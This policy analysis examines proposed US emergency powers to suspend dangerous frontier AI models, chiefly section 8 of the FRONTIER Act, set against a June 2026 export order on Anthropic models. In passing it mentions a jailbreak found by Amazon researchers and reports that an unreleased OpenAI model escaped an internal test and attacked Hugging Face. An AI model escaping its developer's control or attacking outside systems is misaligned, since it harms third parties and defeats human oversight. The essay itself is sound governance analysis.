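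Christoph compares the AI Office's position with the Commission's first year of enforcing the Digital Services Act against large platforms. The Commission opened cases against X within months and then against TikTok, Meta and others. It fined nobody that year, but the platforms began to take the law more seriously. This is encouraging for the AI Office's investigations but less so for its handling of emergencies, since the Commission's case about Grok's pictures of undressed people was still undecided more than ten months after it opened.

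A cooperative American developer would therefore most likely agree to binding commitments, partly because the Commission could ask for something worse. Withdrawal is a more realistic threat against a developer that ignores the Commission, especially one whose model European firms could easily replace.

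## The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders and the rival proposals

American law has no equivalent of the European Commission's power to have a dangerous model withdrawn, and section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would create one. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, about three weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Claude Fable 5. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The House sent the bill to two committees and has not voted on it.

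### What the Secretary would have to find

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The U.S. House of Representatives text limits this to three kinds of incident. In the first, the model gives someone help that is not publicly available in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. In the second, it acts without meaningful human oversight, either in a cyberattack or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. In the third, it escapes the control of its developer or user. Property includes intangible property but not the value of shares, so a hack that reduced a bank's market value by $2 billion would not count for that reason alone.

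The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk has to exist now, but the deaths need not be close. Suppose a model can coach an amateur through making a virus, and the work takes a year. The risk is present from the day the model is available, even though nobody will die that month. Diekema's conditions for overruling parents require the harm itself to be imminent, so under them the state would have to wait. Section 8 would let the Secretary act on the first day, which seems right, because nobody could tell when the virus was nearly finished. But the word "imminent" therefore restrains the Secretary much less than it appears to.

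The bill doesn't specify how likely the disaster must be. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 100,000 people is surely material. A one-in-a-thousand chance of $1.1 billion in damage might also meet the definition, even though the expected loss is $1.1 million, less than a day's earnings for a company that makes $50 million a month from its model.

Section 8 does not require the Secretary to consider what people would lose if a model were suspended. Elsewhere, the bill makes the largest developers hire independent verification organisations, private assessors licensed by the Commerce Department, to check whether a company's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model could pass that test because hospitals depend on it, and the Secretary could still suspend it without mentioning the hospitals. A judge might later find the order arbitrary,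 but the hospitals would already have lost the model.

The Secretary must put the finding in writing, with the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published relevant methods, the written finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. But section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish any methods, so a Secretary could avoid the assessment by publishing none. The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, a new official whom the Secretary appoints, but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement.

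According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, an assessor that decides a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. An assessor normally loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had reported the fault and the developer had failed to correct it. This gives assessors a good reason to report faults, although the developer chooses and retains them. The Secretary can act without a referral and is not required to act on one.

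### From a provisional order to a final one

The written finding can come weeks after the order. The Secretary may first issue a provisional order based on a "preliminary determination" that the risk exists, without a technical assessment. Before doing so, the Secretary must normally give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. If the danger is too close to allow these steps, the Secretary can skip them, but must explain why in writing, serve the explanation with the order and then promptly give the developer a chance to fix the problem.

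A provisional order binds the developer as soon as it arrives. The order must describe the conduct that creates the danger, give its preliminary basis, set a timetable and state what would end the order. If a repair could remove the danger, the order must also describe the repair.

A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for an expedited hearing, and the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. The order lapses seven days after the decision, or on the 45th day if that comes sooner, unless the Secretary has issued a final order. The Secretary cannot issue another provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different.

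At the hearing the Secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order, and section 8 makes no exception for secret intelligence. The Secretary also has the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order, a phrase the bill does not define. US procurement rules use the phrase for suspending a contractor during an investigation. There it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is less than "more likely than not". Such a low standard is acceptable for an order that lasts a few weeks. It is harder to defend letting the Secretary pick the hearing officer and make the final determination.

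A final order requires the full written finding, and the Secretary can issue one only while the provisional order is still in force. A final order lasts up to 90 days and can be renewed for up to 90 days at a time. Each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts, and the bill does not limit the number of renewals. The final order requires fuller documentation than the provisional one, but the bill does not set a higher standard of proof for it.

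The Secretary must rescind either kind of order early if the developer has met its conditions or the danger has passed. The developer can apply for this, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer.

Courts may not review a provisional order until a final order has replaced it, unless the developer claims that section 8 or the Secretary's authority under the Act is unconstitutional. A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days. The judge can overturn the order if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it.

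The exception for constitutional claims is too narrow. In March 2026 Anthropic won its first ruling against the Pentagon 17 days after suing. The judge found that officials had probably retaliated against the company for its speech. A company with the same complaint about a provisional order might have to wait up to 45 days, because it would be challenging how the Secretary used the power, not the power itself. American courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims, so a judge might hear the case anyway. The drafters could remove the doubt by adding retaliation claims to the exception.

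Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted as a new violation. At the maximum fine, a company that earns $3 billion a year from a model, or about $8.2 million a day, would lose money by refusing, but one that earns $30 million a day could afford to pay. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order would also face up to ten years in prison, which executives are likely to take more seriously than a fine on the company. The order would also bind affiliates, successors and anyone who knows of it and helps the developer to break it.

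Unless the order provides otherwise, it covers modified versions of the model and any later model trained substantially on the original's outputs, so the developer could not avoid it by changing the model slightly or renaming it.

### The June order on section 8's timetable

Suppose section 8 had been law when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and he had served a provisional order on 12 June.

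| Date | What section 8 would have required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | An order that gives its basis, its conditions for ending and any repair that would remove the danger | Lutnick's letter required a licence "until further notice" |
| 15 June | A copy of the order for four congressional committees by this date | Anthropic's engineers were in talks in Washington |
| 22 June | A request for a hearing by this date | Both models were still offline |
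| 26 June | An answer by this date, if Anthropic had asked on 12 June for the order to end | Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos again |
| 30 June | Nothing | Lutnick lifted the controls |
| 22 July | A decision by this date, if Anthropic had asked for a hearing on 22 June | Fable had been back for three weeks |
| 27 July | The end of the order, unless a final order had replaced it | |

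The actual controls ended 27 days before section 8 would have required them to end. Even if Anthropic had asked for a hearing on the first day, the Secretary could have waited until 12 July to decide. So the time limits would not have helped Anthropic, though they would matter in a dispute that neither side wanted to settle. A final order issued on 27 July could have run until 25 October, and Anthropic could not have asked a judge to examine the evidence until the Secretary issued that order.

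Section 8 would have made more difference on the first afternoon. To skip notice under the bill, Lutnick would have had to explain in writing why a danger that officials had known about since the day before could not wait until Monday. He could have done so if he believed criminals were about to copy the technique, but he would have had to state that belief, and Anthropic could have challenged it at the hearing.

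He would also have had to identify the danger and describe any repair that could remove it. That would have let Anthropic start on the right repair that evening.

The order could have been narrower. Section 8 lets the Secretary restrict particular people, uses or ways of accessing a model, or only versions that lack a named safeguard. Lutnick could have allowed Fable to run, without a rule about nationality, on condition that a filter stopped the technique Amazon's researchers had found. Anthropic later built such a filter.

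### Whether the June facts met the test

On the public evidence, they probably did not. Anthropic said the jailbreak had turned up minor, already known flaws, which are far less serious than an incident that costs $1 billion.

The government's better argument was that the technique might unlock other abilities. If it had exposed the hacking ability that Anthropic reserved for vetted users of Mythos, an attack on a payment network or a power grid would have been foreseeable. A preliminary determination of that risk might have been enough for a provisional order. Lutnick would have needed facts for a final order, and Anthropic says the government's own testers later thought well of Fable's original safeguards.

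Anthropic's main defence in June was that weaker models could do the same things. Section 8 would have made that defence harder to use. The bill excludes risks from information that the public can already get in a substantially similar form, but only from "a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). A published list of software flaws would therefore count in Anthropic's favour, but the same flaws found by the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 would not.

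Anthropic would still have had an argument, because the bill's weapons provision covers only help that "is not publicly available", and that phrase has no exception for AI models. Anthropic could say that help from GPT-5.5 was publicly available to anyone with an account. The government would reply that the exclusion shows what Congress meant. The government's reading fits the bill as a whole better, but a judge could accept either.

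Maldonado's proposed test would count the existence of rival models in the developer's favour. But any developer could then defend a dangerous release by pointing to another company's, and the least careful company would in effect set the standard for all. Maldonado's point fits better in the choice of remedy. Before suspending one model, the Secretary should have to explain how much safer people would be while similar models stayed online.

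The bill also might not cover Fable 5 at all. Section 8 applies only to models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, counting any later fine-tuning. Anthropic said in December 2026 that it had used less than that to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. Since developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, the bill would cover fewer of the dangerous models each year unless Congress amended it.

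### Ways round section 8

The bill would make section 8 the only way any federal official, including the president, could limit a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other order on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue at once. This clause is the most valuable part of the section for developers, because without it officials could avoid the section's careful procedure by using a different law.

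The protection depends on the official's reason for the order. Lutnick's letter in June cited the risk that foreign military intelligence agencies would get the models. Spying does not by itself kill anyone or destroy property, so he could argue that the export rules were still available to him. Anthropic could reply that the clause also covers orders based "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, and that the jailbreak was the real cause. A judge would then need emails and sworn statements to determine why Lutnick acted. A model below the computing-power threshold would have no protection even if he admitted acting because of catastrophic risk.

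A government could also get around the clause by making a request. The clause covers any official action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, which might include the request that delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. But OpenAI could already have refused that request, and declaring it unenforceable would not have made refusing any safer.

Congress could close most of the first gap by covering any order that restricts a model because of what it can do, whatever the danger. That would make it harder for the Commerce Department to keep models from hostile governments, so the department would presumably want a separate procedure for secret intelligence. That procedure could still include a written basis, a time limit and a judge.

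The clause binds only federal officials. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose safety information, undergo outside audits and report incidents. It would preserve general laws and laws that protect minors, so most of Florida's and Oregon's claims against OpenAI would survive.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act*, introduced the same day with Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would instead give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers a system if the computing to train it would cost over $100 million and an operator earned at least $500 million from offering it to others in the previous year.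 Because of the revenue test, a company could have a very capable model on the market for months before the law applied to it.

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, but the bill might not have covered that attack. Under the bill, a reportable incident must happen outside "structured testing" and involve a system that the company offers to others. The attack began in an internal test of an unreleased model. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act does not have this gap because it applies to development and internal use.

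However, the attack might not have been big enough for section 8. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that the FRONTIER Act would give the government a lot of information but let it act only on large events. Developers would have to report a loss of control within 72 hours even if it harmed nobody, while an emergency order requires the risk of a catastrophe. Even an escape that does little damage is evidence of what later ones might do. If a model has already broken out and attacked a real company, a Secretary could reasonably call a far worse attack foreseeable, though whether it was also "material" would be open to argument.

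### Anthropic's and OpenAI's designs

Anthropic had asked for a law two days before the order against it. On 10 June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that President Trump's executive order of 2 June should go further and require testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and said the government should have their release "blocked or reversed" if they failed to meet high safety standards. He would limit this power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three.

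The *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay describes how this could work, offering options and not a finished law. An agency could act in four situations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required safety reports or the independent evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not qualified or not independent.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
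4. The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with the safeguards working.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic's suggested safeguards include barring the agency from acting on its own view of the danger and requiring it to sue. In an urgent case it might restrict a model first, but the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

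This gives a company much better protection than section 8 does. The order ends unless the government goes to court and wins. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer has to go to court, and can do so only after the Secretary has issued a final order. Anthropic also wants the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standard. Officials did not do that in June, when they restricted Anthropic's models and left other companies' alone.

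The weakness of Anthropic's design is that it is slow. Amazon, not an official evaluator, found the Fable jailbreak. Under the strictest version of the design, the agency could not have acted on 12 June unless an evaluator or Anthropic had first declared the risk significant. People usually find jailbreaks after release, when thousands of them start looking. A workable law would have to let the agency order a new evaluation within a day or two, and perhaps restrict the model while the evaluator worked.

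Amodei went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists his five principles for a law. Developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it and before using it internally. Government agencies or authorised outsiders would test models and could block unsafe ones. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's. A new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help build its successor. Regulators could also block the training or release of a model above a given level of ability if its safeguards did not match that level.

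The last of Amodei's principles would require the developer of a sufficiently capable model to show that its safeguards were good enough before it could continue. This is closer to a permit, like the ones California requires for driverless cars, than to an emergency order under section 8, which lets a developer carry on until the Secretary finds a danger. The drawback is that a slow, understaffed or hostile regulator can hold up a safe model by not being satisfied with its safeguards.

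Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* notes that Amodei presents the five principles as a minimum and opposes a broad ban on state laws. Others think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who with Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first.

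OpenAI's June proposal would have outsiders evaluate models but would not let them block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as a sharply different answer from Anthropic's. It adds that most of what the scheme needs does not exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of it. An evaluator without a veto can still be useful, since few companies would want to release a model that an official tester had called dangerous. But the company would still make the final decision, so the proposal does not help when a developer refuses to stop despite the evaluator's objections.

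### The June executive order and California's SB 1047

President Trump's executive order of 2 June also leaves the decision with the developer, because the testing it set up is voluntary. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) treats the order and the export controls on Anthropic as parts of one unprecedented expansion of federal oversight. The two measures worked poorly together. Government testers helped examine Fable's safeguards before its release, but another part of the government shut it down three days later. A voluntary review gives officials information without committing them to any decision.

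Maldonado suggests that Congress turn the order into a statute, so that a later president could not easily reverse it, and protect the information companies disclose. A statute could also require the Secretary to point to a new fact before suspending a model that government testers had already cleared. That would give companies a reason to volunteer for review, and an official who changed his mind within three days would have to explain what he had learned.

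California came close to giving its courts such a power in 2024. A state bill, SB 1047, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 calculations. It would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down completely, and barred them from releasing one that carried an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have asked a judge to stop a company that broke these rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

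Newsom's objection applies equally to the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models has strengthened that objection. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would start at 10^25 calculations, as the EU does, and its framework suggests moving to a test based on ability. An ability test is fairer but harder to apply in advance, because nobody knows what a model can do until it is built and tested. A law could use computing power to decide which developers must submit to testing, and the results to decide which of them can receive an order.

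In his June essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic preferred disclosure rules in those years because it was not yet clear what form the dangers would take, and a detailed law might have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. Anthropic supported disclosure rules in California, New York and Illinois, and Amodei now says the risks have become clear enough for binding regulation. Some of the evidence for those risks came from watching released models, which is an argument for waiting to regulate, but only because nothing terrible happened in the meantime.

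### The case against a statutory power

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that a power to stop dangerous models is also a power over the people who build them. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his complaint that Amodei's November essay devotes pages to aligning AI but none to aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. Le Pogam also says that rules only the richest laboratories can afford to follow let those laboratories write the rules and shut out everyone else.

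The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic and the order against Fable both support the first half of that argument. Section 8 would give the Commerce Secretary a formal power over every leading AI company. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats began investigating that month whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family had influenced his decisions on chip exports. They have not established that, but section 8 should have a rule of its own, which it now lacks, requiring a Secretary with a financial interest in a developer or its rival to hand the case to someone else.

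The argument that regulation shuts out competitors is weaker against section 8 than against Amodei's plan. An emergency order costs nothing to a company that never receives one, and the smallest firms fall below the threshold. Mandatory evaluators and waiting periods cost money, but the FRONTIER Act applies its most expensive duties only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A more realistic fear is that a leading laboratory would persuade officials to suspend a rival. In June, at least five companies besides Amazon called the administration about a competitor's model. Some may have been sincerely worried, but an official could not easily tell which ones.

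The free-speech objection is also serious. People use these models to read, write and argue, so a suspension stops a great deal of lawful expression before anybody has broken the law. American courts are most suspicious of restrictions of this kind. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the US Supreme Court held that a censor must go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. Section 8 instead keeps judges out for up to 45 days and then leaves the developer to sue.

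Defenders can answer that an order against a model that helps make nerve gas restricts what a machine does, not what anyone wants to say, and that courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are speech. This argument works well for an order that blocks one dangerous ability, but badly for one that switches off a whole model used mostly for homework and spreadsheets. The bill allows narrow orders but does not require the Secretary to choose the narrowest one that would remove the danger. Requiring this, and letting a judge review a provisional order within a week or two, would answer most of the constitutional objection.

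Critics can fairly call the standard arbitrary as well. "Foreseeable and material" could describe a danger that is nearly certain or one that is merely conceivable. The written finding, the evidence at the hearing and the reports to Congress make it harder for a Secretary to invent a danger, but a company still cannot learn from them in advance which models are safe to release. Publishing the methods would help, so the Secretary should have to do that before using the power, except perhaps against a danger that nobody had foreseen.

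The most practical objection is Maldonado's warning that a halt at home could drive customers to open-weight and foreign models. Section 8 covers development and release, so it can stop an American company from publishing weights. The bill defines a developer as any entity operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", which might cover a Chinese company with American customers, but a fine against that company would probably be hard to collect.

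The reply is that stopping the most capable model still gives defenders time. Amodei estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A provisional order followed by a final order and one renewal could last 225 days, about seven and a half months. By then a Chinese model might well have the same ability, in which case renewing the order would mainly hurt the American company. The time is useful if defenders use it to repair software or prepare vaccines. A Secretary who renewed an order should therefore have to report what the government did in the previous 90 days.

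None of these objections shows that officials would have less power without a statute. The export law they used in June gives a developer even less protection than section 8 would. Maldonado calls this governing "by ad-hoc ultimatum". Without section 8, officials could still use the export law, and a future Secretary would know that it had worked. The critics' case is strongest against a law that adds a new power and leaves the old ones in place, so the weakness of the exclusivity clause matters a great deal.

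### The bill's prospects

Supporters describe the FRONTIER Act as an improvement on a draft that Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June. Capitol Releases quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who called it "meaningfully better", and Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who said it was "actually worth going for". In *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, the lobbying group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected mainly that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations and that it limits state laws.

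That limit has since divided the sponsors. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would preserve state laws that are stronger than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The revision would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. None of the reported changes concerns section 8.

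Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 will die with the current Congress and would have to be reintroduced. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that Obernolte hopes to pass his AI bill before then, though the details in the article match the June draft. Lieu also wants a vote on the AI Kill Switch Act before the deadline. In January he becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus, his party's fourth-highest post in the chamber.

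Democrats will then control both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will still need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump could veto whatever passes. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects both parties to support rules for the most advanced models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. The Leadership Now Project, which represents business leaders, also called in November for the government to be able to halt the release of catastrophically risky models.

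The new majority may be more willing than the old one to limit the Secretary, and could use Trahan's rewrite to do so, because it has promised to investigate the administration's dealings with technology companies. Letting a judge review provisional orders would probably be the most useful change. It need not slow the response to a real emergency, since the order could stay in force during the review.
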